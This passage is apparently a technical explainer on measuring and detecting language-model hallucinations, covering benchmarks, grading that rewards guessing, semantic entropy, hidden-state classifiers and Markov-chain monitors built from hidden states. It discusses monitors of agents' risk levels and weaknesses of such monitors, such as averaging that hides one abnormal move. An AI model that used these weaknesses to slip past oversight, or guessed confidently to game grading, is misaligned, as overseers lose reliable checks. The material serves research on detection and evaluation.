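The best-known early test is TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, 437 of which were produced with an adversarial procedure. One question asks what happens to a person who eats watermelon seeds. The correct answer is "Nothing happens", and a typical false one is that watermelons grow in the stomach. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes TruthfulQA as saturated, meaning that modern models score too well for it to separate them. It can still reveal damage to a small derived model, as in Paramkusham's tests of fine-tuning, but a good score is weak evidence that a model is reliable on obscure facts.

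OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) tests obscure facts with 4,326 short questions, such as the birth date of a little-known artist. A judge model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted ones. With N questions, A attempts and C correct answers,

F = 2C / (N + A)

The table shows results for two OpenAI models, taken from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the 2025 paper. The last column is calculated from the formula.

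| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | F (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 23.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.9 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini has a higher F, but only by 2.5 points, because F also rewards some guessing. Attempting one more question raises F on average if the chance of being right is above F/2, so a guess with a 12% chance of being right would improve GPT-5-mini's score.

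A more current test is *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so abstaining leaves the score unchanged. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The real improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

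Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all replies that are not fully correct, including abstentions. By that formula, Fable 5.2's rate is about 57% (12 of 21). Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model that abstained on every question would score 0%. The rate measures how a model handles questions it fails to answer correctly, so it is a poor guide to how often a user will receive a false answer. The share of wrong answers among all questions, or among attempted ones, is a better measure of that.

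None of these rates applies directly to everyday use, because benchmark designers select difficult questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions that reflect real users' interests but were hard for a group of open models. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered wrongly. This puts those three models at a disadvantage against models whose errors were not used to select questions.

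### Long answers

A biography or a legal memo may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits a long answer into individual claims, checks each against a reliable source, and reports the percentage that the source supports. If the source supports 17 of 20 claims, the score is 85%.

Many answers can contain a false claim even when few claims are false. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with 50 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one falsehood. A model can also improve its score by making only a few safe claims, so an evaluator should measure omissions too, as many medical scoring guides do.

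*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tests models in conversations that start from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. The model must cite a source for each factual claim. A judge model then retrieves the full text of the sources, including PDFs, and checks whether they support the claims. Even the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. This rate includes true claims that the cited source does not support, so it is not the share of claims that are false. For a lawyer who relies on the citations, an unsupported claim may matter just as much as a false one.

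### How grading can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations begin in pretraining and persist because of how developers test models. A model can learn spelling from recurring patterns in its training text, but it can't infer a person's birthday that way. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

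The proof turns the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. When false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are calibrated, the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. The classifier can't reliably judge birthdays absent from the training text, so the model must also make errors when it generates them. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

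Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above 0.

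A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when p > L / (1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the evaluator sets L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second value as 2.) Artificial Analysis' net score therefore corresponds to t = 0.5. The table compares two imaginary models on 100 questions:

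| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 50 − 3 × 10 = 20 |

Model A is more accurate but scores worse than a model that always abstains. Model B comes out ahead at any threshold above 0.25.

Researchers have long used such penalties, but Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the prompt, and doing this in mainstream benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests. In the 2026 paper, they tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the model's average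 score from 0.46 to 0.55.

### Objections to the incentive account

The evidence that grading causes hallucinations to persist is indirect. Kalai and colleagues prove that grading by accuracy rewards guessing, but they do not show that this is why developers' models guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so a developer can accept lower accuracy to get fewer errors. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the explanation in the model's internal workings. The two explanations are compatible, because training that rewards guessing could have produced those workings.

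A stated penalty may also fail to control a model's behaviour. The four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found much weaker control in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by only −0.8 points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold. Poor knowledge of their own accuracy cannot fully explain this, because the threshold still had little effect when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct.

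One objection is that developers had not trained these models to follow thresholds. Moon trained one of them, OLMo 3 7B, on two thresholds, but it did not follow new ones consistently. A version trained on four thresholds abstained more as the threshold rose, but still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance. The results for the four leading models suggest that larger models can do better, though not yet well. A high abstention rate at one threshold is poor evidence that a model weighs its confidence against the stakes, so evaluators should test several thresholds.

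Another objection is that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is an advantage of ordinary tests. They reply that people also guess more in exams than in daily life because they know how exams are scored, and that a stated rule lets a model make the same distinction. They also argue that no single model can be best for everyone without a stated threshold, since a cautious model scores better when the penalty for errors is high and a bold one scores better when it is low.

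Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is crude. "Probably in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday, but it fits none of these categories. The scheme also treats a date that is off by one day the same as one that is off by a century.

OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It also argues that better accuracy will not eliminate them, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. Kalai and colleagues show that hallucination is avoidable in principle by describing a system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It is harder to determine whether a model can avoid hallucination and still answer as wide a range of questions as users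 expect.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A hallucination rate describes a model as a whole, but a user wants to know whether a particular answer is false. One way to check is to ask the model the same question several times. If it has no firm basis for an answer, its invented details are likely to vary between responses.

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, in the form that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It works in four steps:

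1. Sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Group answers that have the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model judges.
3. Estimate the probability p(c) of each group c, most simply as its share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p(c) × log p(c), and flag the answer if this is above a threshold.

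Suppose we ask a model ten times where a certain painter was born. Seven answers give Paris, in different words, two give Lyon and one gives Nice. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80, in natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant Paris, and 2.30 if all ten named different cities. If the answers were not grouped by meaning, ten different wordings of "Paris" would also give 2.30, and differences in wording would be counted as uncertainty.

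Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model makes consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten samples, giving an entropy of 0. A question with many good answers, such as a request for a good novel, produces high entropy even when no answer is false. Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and semantic entropy can be only slightly better than a signal as simple as answer length.

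Some newer methods measure how similar the samples are without sorting them into groups. *When can you TRUST Large Language Models?* computes uncertainty from how similar several outputs are in meaning, which requires no access to the model's internals. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) had ten small open models answer 200 questions 150 times each, and converted every answer into a vector. Correct answers to a question lay closer together than false ones.

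Ricco and colleagues used 30 to 50 labelled answers to classify the rest with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, above 90%. This reduces the work of labelling a large collection, but it does not help with a new question that has no labelled answers. They also kept only questions that a model sometimes answered correctly, which excludes consistent errors.

An alternative that takes less compute than sampling is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability of "yes". This probability, called P(True), has to be recalibrated on labelled examples before it can be used as the probability that the answer is correct. Moon found that the recalibration may not carry over to other data. At t = 0.75, a threshold on P(True) calibrated on one set of trivia questions gave worse results on another set than telling the model that it could abstain.

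### Classifiers on hidden states

A detector can also use the hidden states from a single answer. Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (2023), short for "Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations", is an early example. An evaluator collects statements known to be true or false, runs each through the language model and records a hidden state from one layer. A small neural network learns to predict the label from the hidden state, and can then score how likely a new statement is to be true. Abstract models also use hidden states, but track how they change from token to token as well.

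A SAPLMA classifier can detect a consistent error if the hidden states separate it from true statements. The classifier adds little computation because the language model computes the hidden states anyway. But it requires labelled data and access to the model's internals, and it may learn the topic or style of the false statements instead of their falsity. Testing it on topics absent from its training data is one safeguard.

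Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, studied what the hidden states contain. They gave three LLaMA-2 models questions from TruthfulQA, each once with a correct answer and once with a false one. They then compared the final hidden state after the question alone (s₁) with the final hidden state after the false answer (s₂) and after the correct answer (s₃). Their "awareness score" is

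cos(s₁, s₂) − cos(s₁, s₃)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The average score was positive for all three models, so a correct answer changed the hidden state more than a false one did. The middle layers were more useful for detection than the others.

Part of this difference may come from wording. Unlike "Nothing happens", the false answer about watermelon seeds mentions watermelons again, which could by itself keep the hidden state closer to where it started. The models also processed answers that someone else had written, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that errors in a model's own writing can be harder to detect.

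### Errors in the ground truth

Measured hallucination rates and detection scores both depend on labels that may be wrong. Haas and colleagues found incorrect answers and many near-duplicates in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. After they removed duplicates and balanced the topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F-score of 54.0%. The same model scored 58.4% after they also corrected or removed questions with conflicting sources and accepted a range of values for numerical answers, so faults in the test had lowered its earlier score by several points.

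Judge models also make errors. To find ambiguous cases, Haas and colleagues had a judge grade the same replies ten times. They then read the replies whose grades varied most. Some gave a nearly correct number, such as 180 when the reference answer was 200. Others stated that the information did not exist, which could count as either an error or an abstention.

These distinctions matter more when wrong answers carry a penalty. At t = 0.75, a judge that mistakes an abstention for an error lowers the model's score by 3 points, and one that marks a right answer as wrong lowers it by 4. Misgrading two right answers out of 100 therefore lowers the total by 8 points, enough to reverse a close comparison.

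Automatic grading varies widely in quality. In Moon's study, a judge model matched human labels on 97.1% of 240 random replies, while a program that searched for the reference answer and for abstention phrases matched them on 83.8%. Two of the study's planned tests gave different results depending on which grader Moon used. Ricco and colleagues' judge model agreed with people on 87.9% of 1,000 answers. They trained their classifier on the judge's labels, so its F1 score above 90% partly measures how well it reproduces those labels, including the wrong ones.

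An evaluator can correct a measured rate by having people label a sample. If the judge flags a share d of false answers and a share f of true ones, and the measured hallucination rate is m, the estimated true rate is

(m − f) / (d − f)

With m = 12%, d = 90% and f = 5%, the estimate is 8.2%. The correction assumes that the judge is equally reliable for every model. That may not hold, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, which would favour models that give longer answers.

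People are not always a reliable standard either. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) avoids uncertain sources by asking 29 models about the author's own life. Judge models identified the known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93. The ground truth is unusually good, but one person's biography is a narrow test, and a model's score depends heavily on how much its training text contained about that person.

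Contamination is another problem, because a model that has memorised a public test appears to hallucinate less than it does elsewhere. Evaluators can check for this by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the two sets. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models and found an average difference of only 0.2 points in net score, so memorisation had evidently not distorted the results much. *The FACTS Leaderboard* also keeps half of its questions private.

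Some evaluations count any program that fails its tests as a hallucination. A program can fail because it is too slow, the model misread the task or the test is wrong, and none of these involves a false statement presented as fact. A call to a nonexistent library function is closer to the usual meaning of hallucination, as is a false claim that the code passed its tests. Kalai and colleagues' theory covers all errors, but they treat hallucinations as a special case, so the theory does not justify using the two words interchangeably.

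Counting a poor summary of code as a hallucination causes similar trouble if "poor" means little overlap with a reference summary. "Returns the smallest value" and "Returns the largest value" share three of their four words, but they can't both be true of the same function. If the first is the reference, the second could score higher than an accurate summary in different words. A detector trained on such labels learns to predict failed tests or unusual wording, and its AUROC should be reported as a measure of how well it predicts those.

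## Building an abstract model from hidden states

An abstract model represents a text as a path through a limited number of abstract states. The basic procedure is to group hidden states and count transitions. In LUNA, Song and colleagues also compress the hidden states before grouping them, and at the end they attach semantics values, which make it possible to score new texts. Every step discards information that later steps cannot recover.

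### Recording and compressing hidden states

The evaluator first runs the language model on a set of texts and saves the hidden states for each token. An abstract model needs ordinary texts as a reference to flag out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs, and labeled true and false answers to flag hallucinations.

Hidden states take up a lot of storage. Saving all 131,072 numbers that Llama-7b produces per token takes about 262 gigabytes for 10,000 texts of 100 tokens, at two bytes per number, compared with 8 gigabytes for a single layer. Which of these Song and colleagues used is not entirely clear. They describe a state as all 131,072 numbers, but when they test the method without compression, they give the full size as 4,096, which is one layer. Wei and colleagues use only the middle layer, reasoning that early layers contain low-level features and late ones may already reflect the decision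 to answer or refuse.

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the hidden states. It finds the direction in which the recorded hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The evaluator keeps the first k directions and describes each hidden state by its k coordinates along them. For example, if two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, one coordinate can replace both with almost no loss.

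PCA uses no labels, so it keeps the largest variation whatever its cause. If a change of topic moves the hidden state a long way and a false claim moves it only slightly, the first components will mostly describe the topic, and the difference between true and false may be lost. In Song and colleagues' tests, detection was clearly worse with only one component, but showed no trend between 10 components and the full hidden state. Compression to 10 dimensions therefore seems to reduce detection performance very little, though the discarded dimensions may still contain useful information that the later steps fail to use.

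### Grids and clusters

A grid divides each of the k coordinates into m equal intervals, as Omlin and Giles did for recurrent networks. Each cell is an abstract state, so there are mᵏ states. Three dimensions with 5 intervals each give 125 cells, but 10 dimensions with 10 intervals each give ten billion. A million recorded tokens could occupy at most one in 10,000 of those cells. The main problem is that most occupied cells contain too few hidden states to estimate how the language model behaves there. Memory is less of a problem because software can skip the empty cells.

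The grid's boundaries also don't depend on where the hidden states lie. Two nearly identical hidden states go into different abstract states if a boundary falls between them, and several distinct groups in a crowded region may fall inside one cell.

Clustering places the abstract states where the data are. K-means starts with n centres, assigns each hidden state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as a mixture of n overlapping Gaussian distributions, which may differ in size and shape, and estimates how likely each hidden state is to belong to each one. The evaluator chooses n directly, so the number of abstract states does not grow with the number of dimensions. Song and colleagues could therefore keep 512 to 2,048 components for clustering, but only 3 to 10 for grids.

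Clustering also has drawbacks. The result can depend on the random starting point, and a flexible mixture model needs a lot of data. In 2,048 dimensions, the full covariance matrix that describes one cluster's shape has about 2.1 million distinct entries. K-means also assigns every new hidden state to a cluster, however far away the nearest centre is, so an unfamiliar state may look ordinary, whereas a grid would often put it in an empty cell.

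Song and colleagues found that with both kinds of clustering, detection improved quickly as they added abstract states, peaked at around 1,000 and then declined. With grids, detection improved up to a point and then fell to chance level.

### Counting transitions

The simplest abstract model is a discrete-time Markov chain, which moves in steps, here one per token. If N(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from abstract state s to abstract state s′, the transition probability is

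P(s′ | s) = N(s, s′) / (total number of recorded moves out of s)

A move from a state back to itself also counts. Suppose an evaluator has three abstract states, A, B and C, and has recorded ten moves out of each:

| From | Moves to A | Moves to B | Moves to C | Transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 |

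The chain also gives probabilities for several steps ahead. A text in state A can be in C two steps later by passing through A, B or C, so the probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20.

Ten transitions per state are few, and real chains may have fewer. If each of Song and colleagues' 873 ordinary review sentences has 25 tokens, they contain about 21,000 transitions. A chain with 600 abstract states has 360,000 possible transitions, so these sentences could include at most 6% of them. The chain assigns the rest a probability of 0, although many may be normal.

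Rare states cause the opposite error. If the data contain only one move out of a state, that move gets a probability of 1, even if other moves are possible. In a very fine grid, most occupied cells are like this, and most new texts pass through cells that were absent from the data used to build the chain. This probably explains why detection with large grids falls to chance.

### Adding a hidden Markov model

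A hidden Markov model adds a second set of states on top of the abstract ones. These are also called hidden states, but they are not the vectors inside the language model, so "latent states" is a clearer name. At each step, the model moves to a latent state with some transition probability, and that latent state then produces one of the abstract states with some emission probability. An observer sees only the abstract states. The probability of a path o₁ … oₙ is a sum over every sequence of latent states s₁ … sₙ that could have produced it:

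P(o₁ … oₙ) = Σ P(s₁) × P(o₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁) × P(oₙ | sₙ)

With a hidden Markov model, the probability of the next abstract state can depend on the path that led to the current one. Suppose one latent state produces abstract state A 70% of the time and B 30%, while a second produces C 70% of the time and B 30%. At each step, the model has a 90% chance of staying in the same latent state. After the path A-B, the first latent state is probably still active, and the chance that A comes next is 57%. After C-B, it is 13%. An ordinary Markov chain would give the same probability in both cases, because both paths end in B.

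The Baum–Welch algorithm fits the probabilities. Starting from an initial guess, it repeatedly calculates how likely each latent state is at every step of the recorded paths, then adjusts the probabilities to make those paths more likely. The result may be only the best solution near the initial guess. The evaluator must also choose the number of latent states.

Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of these choices:

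| Partition | PCA components | Abstract states | Other choices | Markov chains | Hidden Markov models (100, 200 or 400 latent states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3, 5 or 10 | 5, 10 or 15 intervals per dimension (125 to 5.8 × 10¹¹ cells) | Window of 1, 2 or 3 steps | 27 | 81 |
| Clusters | 512, 1,024 or 2,048 | 200, 400 or 600 | K-means or Gaussian mixture | 18 | 54 |

On average, the plain Markov chains detected failures better than the hidden Markov models on every task. Song and colleagues suggest that a second layer of abstraction loses too much detail. But in *PoLLMgraph*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the reverse for hallucination when they linked truth labels to the latent states. How the labels are attached may therefore matter more than the type of model.

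### Semantics values

The chain so far describes only how the hidden states move. A semantics value adds a measure of how well the language model meets a trust property at a given abstract state or transition.

For hallucination, each abstract state's semantics value is a truth value. To compute it, Song and colleagues first label every answer for truth. On TruthfulQA, they use a version of GPT-3 trained to estimate the probability that an answer is true. On programming tasks, they count an answer as true only if the code passes every test. Each hidden state takes the label of its answer, and the abstract state's truth value is the average of the labels of its hidden states. If an abstract state contains 100 hidden states, 70 from true answers and 30 from false ones, its truth value is 0.7.

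The labels apply to whole answers, although a false answer may go wrong at a single word. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, "Water vapor is denser than air", all the hidden states count as false, including those for "Water vapor is", which could equally begin a true answer. Abstract states that are common in both true and false answers therefore get a truth value near the overall share of true answers, and only states that occur mostly in one kind help distinguish the two. In this example, the truth value falls to 0.01 at "denser", the word that makes the answer false. A user could see where the answer went wrong, though one example does not show how often the method finds the right word. Long answers also influence the averages more than short ones because they contribute more hidden states.

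The method works only if true and false answers produce different hidden states. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues point out in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that studies finding such a difference often use unrealistic synthetic statements, so their results are a weak guide to text the model writes itself.

For OOD and adversarial inputs, Song and colleagues use the transition probability as the semantics value. A high probability means that the transition was common in the reference texts. This method needs no examples of abnormal inputs, which is an advantage when the form of future attacks is unknown.

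### Scoring a text

The score of a text is the average semantics value along its path. For a path of n abstract states s₁ … sₙ with truth values θ,

truth score = (1/n) × Σ θ(sᵢ)

familiarity score = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ)

Low familiarity scores are suspicious. In Song and colleagues' example of OOD detection, an ordinary film review scores 0.78 and one in Shakespearean style scores 0.34.

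Suppose the states in the example chain have truth values of 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. The path A-B-C-C then has a truth score of (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.40. Its three moves have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, so its familiarity score is 0.43. The table compares it with other paths:

| Path | Truth score | Familiarity score |
|---|---|---|
| A-A-A-A | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A-A-B-A | 0.80 | 0.43 |
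| A-B-C-C | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| C-C-C-C | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| C-C-A-A | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The path C-C-C-C is the most familiar and the least truthful. A-A-B-A and A-B-C-C are equally familiar, but one has twice the truth score of the other. Transition probability therefore measures familiarity, not correctness. A language model that often repeats the same misconception will produce a familiar path each time.

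The path C-C-A-A shows a weakness of averaging. It scores higher for familiarity than A-B-C-C, even though its move from C to A never occurred in the reference data and every move in A-B-C-C did. Multiplying the probabilities, which gives the probability of the whole path, yields 0 for C-C-A-A and 0.048 for A-B-C-C. Averaging helps when there is little reference data, because one unrecorded move does not reduce a normal text's score to 0. But it can also hide a single abnormal move in a long text, as perplexity can.

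Familiarity scores are also biased towards monotonous texts. If a state has 50 equally common successors, each move out of it scores only 0.02, even though all 50 are normal. A text that stays in one large state scores much higher. Some of the difference between two texts' scores may therefore reflect how varied the texts are rather than how unusual they are.

### What the Markov assumption discards

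In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, so a text in state B in the example has a 40% chance of moving to A, wherever it was before. In the records, texts that reached B from A might usually return to A, while texts that reached B from C might never move to A, but the row for B averages over both groups.

An abstract model can lose the Markov property because it merges many situations into one state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a language model is equivalent to a Markov chain in which every possible context (the text the model can take into account) is a separate state. A toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a maximum context of three tokens needs 14 states: 2 of length one, 4 of length two and 8 of length three. For GPT-3, the chain would have about 10⁹⁶³² transitions with nonzero probability.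 Merging contexts preserves the Markov property if all contexts in a group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. A few hundred abstract states are very unlikely to meet that condition.

The assumption that a hidden state is a complete summary of the past suited recurrent networks better. Their state vector contains everything the network has kept from earlier input. A transformer also uses stored results from all the earlier tokens when it computes each new token, so the current token's hidden state alone is not a complete summary.

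*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by assuming that the next state depends only on the current one. It used a different kind of chain, which tracks AI agents through five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", as they carry out tasks with software tools. The current level alone predicted the next one with 75.3% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the last two levels together and 83.6% for the last three. But when the paper used the chain to warn of violations, adding the previous level made no difference to the results on 72 test runs. The risk levels already include some history, such as the most sensitive data an agent has read so far. Abstract states built from hidden states are not designed to include history, so the assumption may reduce their accuracy more.

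The same study shows how missing history can produce a misleading result. With all tasks combined, agents at "mild" risk appeared more likely to commit a violation within five steps (46.3%) than agents at "critical" risk (29.5%). This was partly because the chain did not record the type of task. Mild risk was especially common in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Using a separate chain for each type restored the expected order. An evaluator could build separate abstract models for different kinds of text, but each would have less data.

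Another remedy is to treat the last two states as a single state. This turns 600 abstract states into as many as 360,000 pairs, most of which would never appear in the data. LUNA's grid version has a similar option, a window of up to three steps.

### Who can build one

The method needs hidden states, so Song and colleagues used three open models, Alpaca-7b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-13b-Instruct, which are small and old by current standards. For a commercial model with secret weights, only the developer or someone with similar access can build an abstract model. Zhu and colleagues consider this acceptable because the companies that provide such models are usually responsible for detecting their errors. But this restriction leaves customers and most outside researchers unable to check the monitor. An abstract model also describes only one version of one language model. Fine-tuning changes the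 hidden states, so the evaluator has to test the abstract model again and perhaps rebuild it.

Without access to hidden states, an evaluator can still build a chain from an agent's visible behaviour. In *ProbGuard* (2025), each state is a list of yes-or-no facts about the agent's situation, and counts from past runs give the transition probabilities. Ten such facts allow at most 1,024 states. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds to extract compact state machines from records of agents' runs. Its uses include predicting failure and stopping a run early. These methods suit agents whose mistakes show up as a sequence of actions, and are much less useful for a chatbot that gives a single false answer.

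## Checking an abstract model before it is used

The developer of an abstract model has to choose the number of components, how to group hidden states and the type of chain. The surest way to choose is to test each version on known failures, but these may be scarce, and there are no examples of future attacks. In LUNA, Song and colleagues therefore propose twelve metrics for judging an abstract model before anyone uses it, six describing the state machine and six describing the semantics values.

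### Six metrics for the state machine

| Metric | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Succinctness | abstract states ÷ recorded hidden states | Low |
| Coverage | unseen states ÷ abstract states | Low |
| Sensitivity | share of test hidden states that change abstract state when moved by less than ε | Low |
| Sink states | how often a state leads only to itself (pᵢᵢ = 1) | Low, by implication |
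| Stationary distribution entropy | −Σ πᵢ Σ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ, compared with a midpoint | Close to the midpoint |
| Perplexity | (Π 1/pᵢ)^(1/N) over the N moves in a path, compared between normal and abnormal texts | Low for normal texts, with a large gap |

Succinctness measures compression as the number of abstract states divided by the number of recorded hidden states, so lower is better. An abstract model with 600 states for 20,000 recorded hidden states scores 0.03. A model with a single state gets the best possible score but is useless for detection. A fine grid can have far more cells than there are hidden states, and ten billion cells for the same data give a score of 500,000 if the count includes empty cells.

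Despite its name, coverage measures the new hidden states that the abstract model fails to cover, called unseen states. If the model uses a grid, a new hidden state is unseen when it falls outside the grid's outer edges. If the model uses clusters, a new hidden state is unseen when it is farther from its cluster centre than d, the largest distance between a centre and a hidden state in the training data. One outlier in the training data can make d so large that almost no new hidden states count as unseen.

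The grid version has a more serious flaw because it counts any cell inside the outer edges as seen, even if no training text entered it. A very fine grid can therefore have perfect coverage even when most new texts pass through cells the abstract model has no information about. The formula for clusters divides a number of hidden states by a number of abstract states, so the "share" can exceed 1. If 900 new hidden states are too far out and there are 600 clusters, it is 1.5.

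Sensitivity depends on ε and on the number of dimensions. Suppose grid cells are 1 unit wide, hidden states are spread evenly, and ε is 0.05. In one dimension, 10% of hidden states are close enough to a boundary to cross it, compared with 27% in three dimensions and 65% in ten. A single-state model has a sensitivity of 0, the best possible score, because there is no other state to move to. Low sensitivity can also be harmful, because the abstract model will miss an adversarial edit that moves the hidden states only slightly.

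A path that enters a sink state can never leave it. LUNA's website, in *framework design*, describes the concern that the chain "cannot escape some undesirable states". This implies that fewer sinks are better, although the paper gives no preferred direction. A state with a single recorded move, back to itself, also counts as a sink, so the metric partly measures how scarce the data are. The metric also misses larger traps, such as two states that lead only to each other. No path can leave the pair, but neither state is a sink.

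### The entropy of the example chain

Stationary distribution entropy measures how unpredictable the chain's moves are in the long run. In the formula, πᵢ is the share of steps that the chain eventually spends in state i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of a move from i to j. The previous section's example chain had these transition probabilities:

| From | To A | To B | To C | Entropy of the next move | Long-run share |
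|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2/7 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 2/7 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 3/7 |

The shares are stationary, meaning that one more step leaves them unchanged. For example, the share in A after a step is 0.6 × 2/7 + 0.4 × 2/7 = 2/7. Weighting each state's entropy by its share gives

2/7 × 0.90 + 2/7 × 1.05 + 3/7 × 0.50 = 0.77

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

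Song and colleagues want a chain that is neither too predictable nor too random. Their lower reference point is a chain that stays in the same state 95% of the time. With three states and the other 5% split evenly, its entropy is 0.23. Their upper reference point is a chain in which every move is equally likely, which has an entropy of log 3, or 1.10. The midpoint is 0.67, and the example chain is too random because its entropy is about 0.1 higher.

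This midpoint is not necessarily the best value for detecting failures. The measure also depends on features that have little to do with the balance it is meant to capture. If every state can eventually reach a single sink, the sink's long-run share is 1 and the entropy is 0, however varied the other moves are. Scarce data also lower the entropy. With 600 states, the midpoint is about 3.46, but a state with ten recorded moves has an entropy of at most log 10, or 2.30.

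### Perplexity as a gap

Song and colleagues give the perplexity formula for words in a text. For a path of abstract states, the natural equivalent uses the probabilities of the moves. The path A-B-C-C has moves with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, so its perplexity is

(1 / (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8))^(1/3) = 2.75

The path C-C-A-A contains a move that never occurred in the training data, so its perplexity is infinite unless the developer gives such moves a small positive probability.

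According to the paper, normal texts should have a perplexity below 100. This is a weak requirement for a small chain. A chain with 50 states and equally likely moves has a perplexity of 50, even though it has learned nothing about which moves are normal.

Song and colleagues compare abstract models by the KL divergence between the perplexities of normal and abnormal texts, not by the perplexity of normal texts. A developer therefore needs examples of both kinds of text.

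### Six metrics for the semantics values

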